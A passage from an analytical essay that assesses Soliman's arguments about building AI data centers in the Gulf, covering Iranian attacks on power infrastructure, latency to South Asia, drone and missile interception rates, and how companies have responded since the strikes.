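Soliman made an exception in his argument about energy, writing in May that Iranian attacks on Gulf power plants would be "a different order of risk" but had not happened. In July, Iran attacked power plants in Kuwait. The attacks did not bring down the grid, so they did not refute his argument, but the danger he described is no longer hypothetical.

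Being near South Asia is less of an advantage for Gulf data centers than Soliman suggests. He estimates a round trip of 25 to 40 milliseconds between the Gulf and South Asia, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. Saving about 0.15 seconds matters in a voice conversation but matters little when an AI model takes several seconds to answer. Training a model doesn't require nearby users. A data center in Mumbai would also be closer to Indian users than one in Abu Dhabi.

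Soliman also considers defending AI data centers "eminently feasible." He reports that Iran launched 5,208 drones and 2,201 ballistic missiles through May 6, and that about 95 percent of the drones and 93 percent of the missiles failed to hit anything, while 253 drones and 150 missiles hit something. At that rate, a raid of 20 drones on one site would probably score at least one hit, so the figures do not support building a gigawatt in one place without further protection. Soliman instead wants capacity spread over several sites, with backup power and protection included in the design from the start.

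Companies' behavior since March supports Winter-Levy's argument about essential services. Most of Amazon's Gulf customers moved their work abroad, and the UAE's central bank loosened its residency rule so that banks could do the same. Companies' behavior also supports Soliman's prediction that Gulf states would keep building, though they are building in stages of 100 or 200 megawatts that they can stop. His expectation that American companies would return quickly is still unproven. No foreign tenant appears to have publicly signed a new Gulf lease of a gigawatt or more since the strikes.
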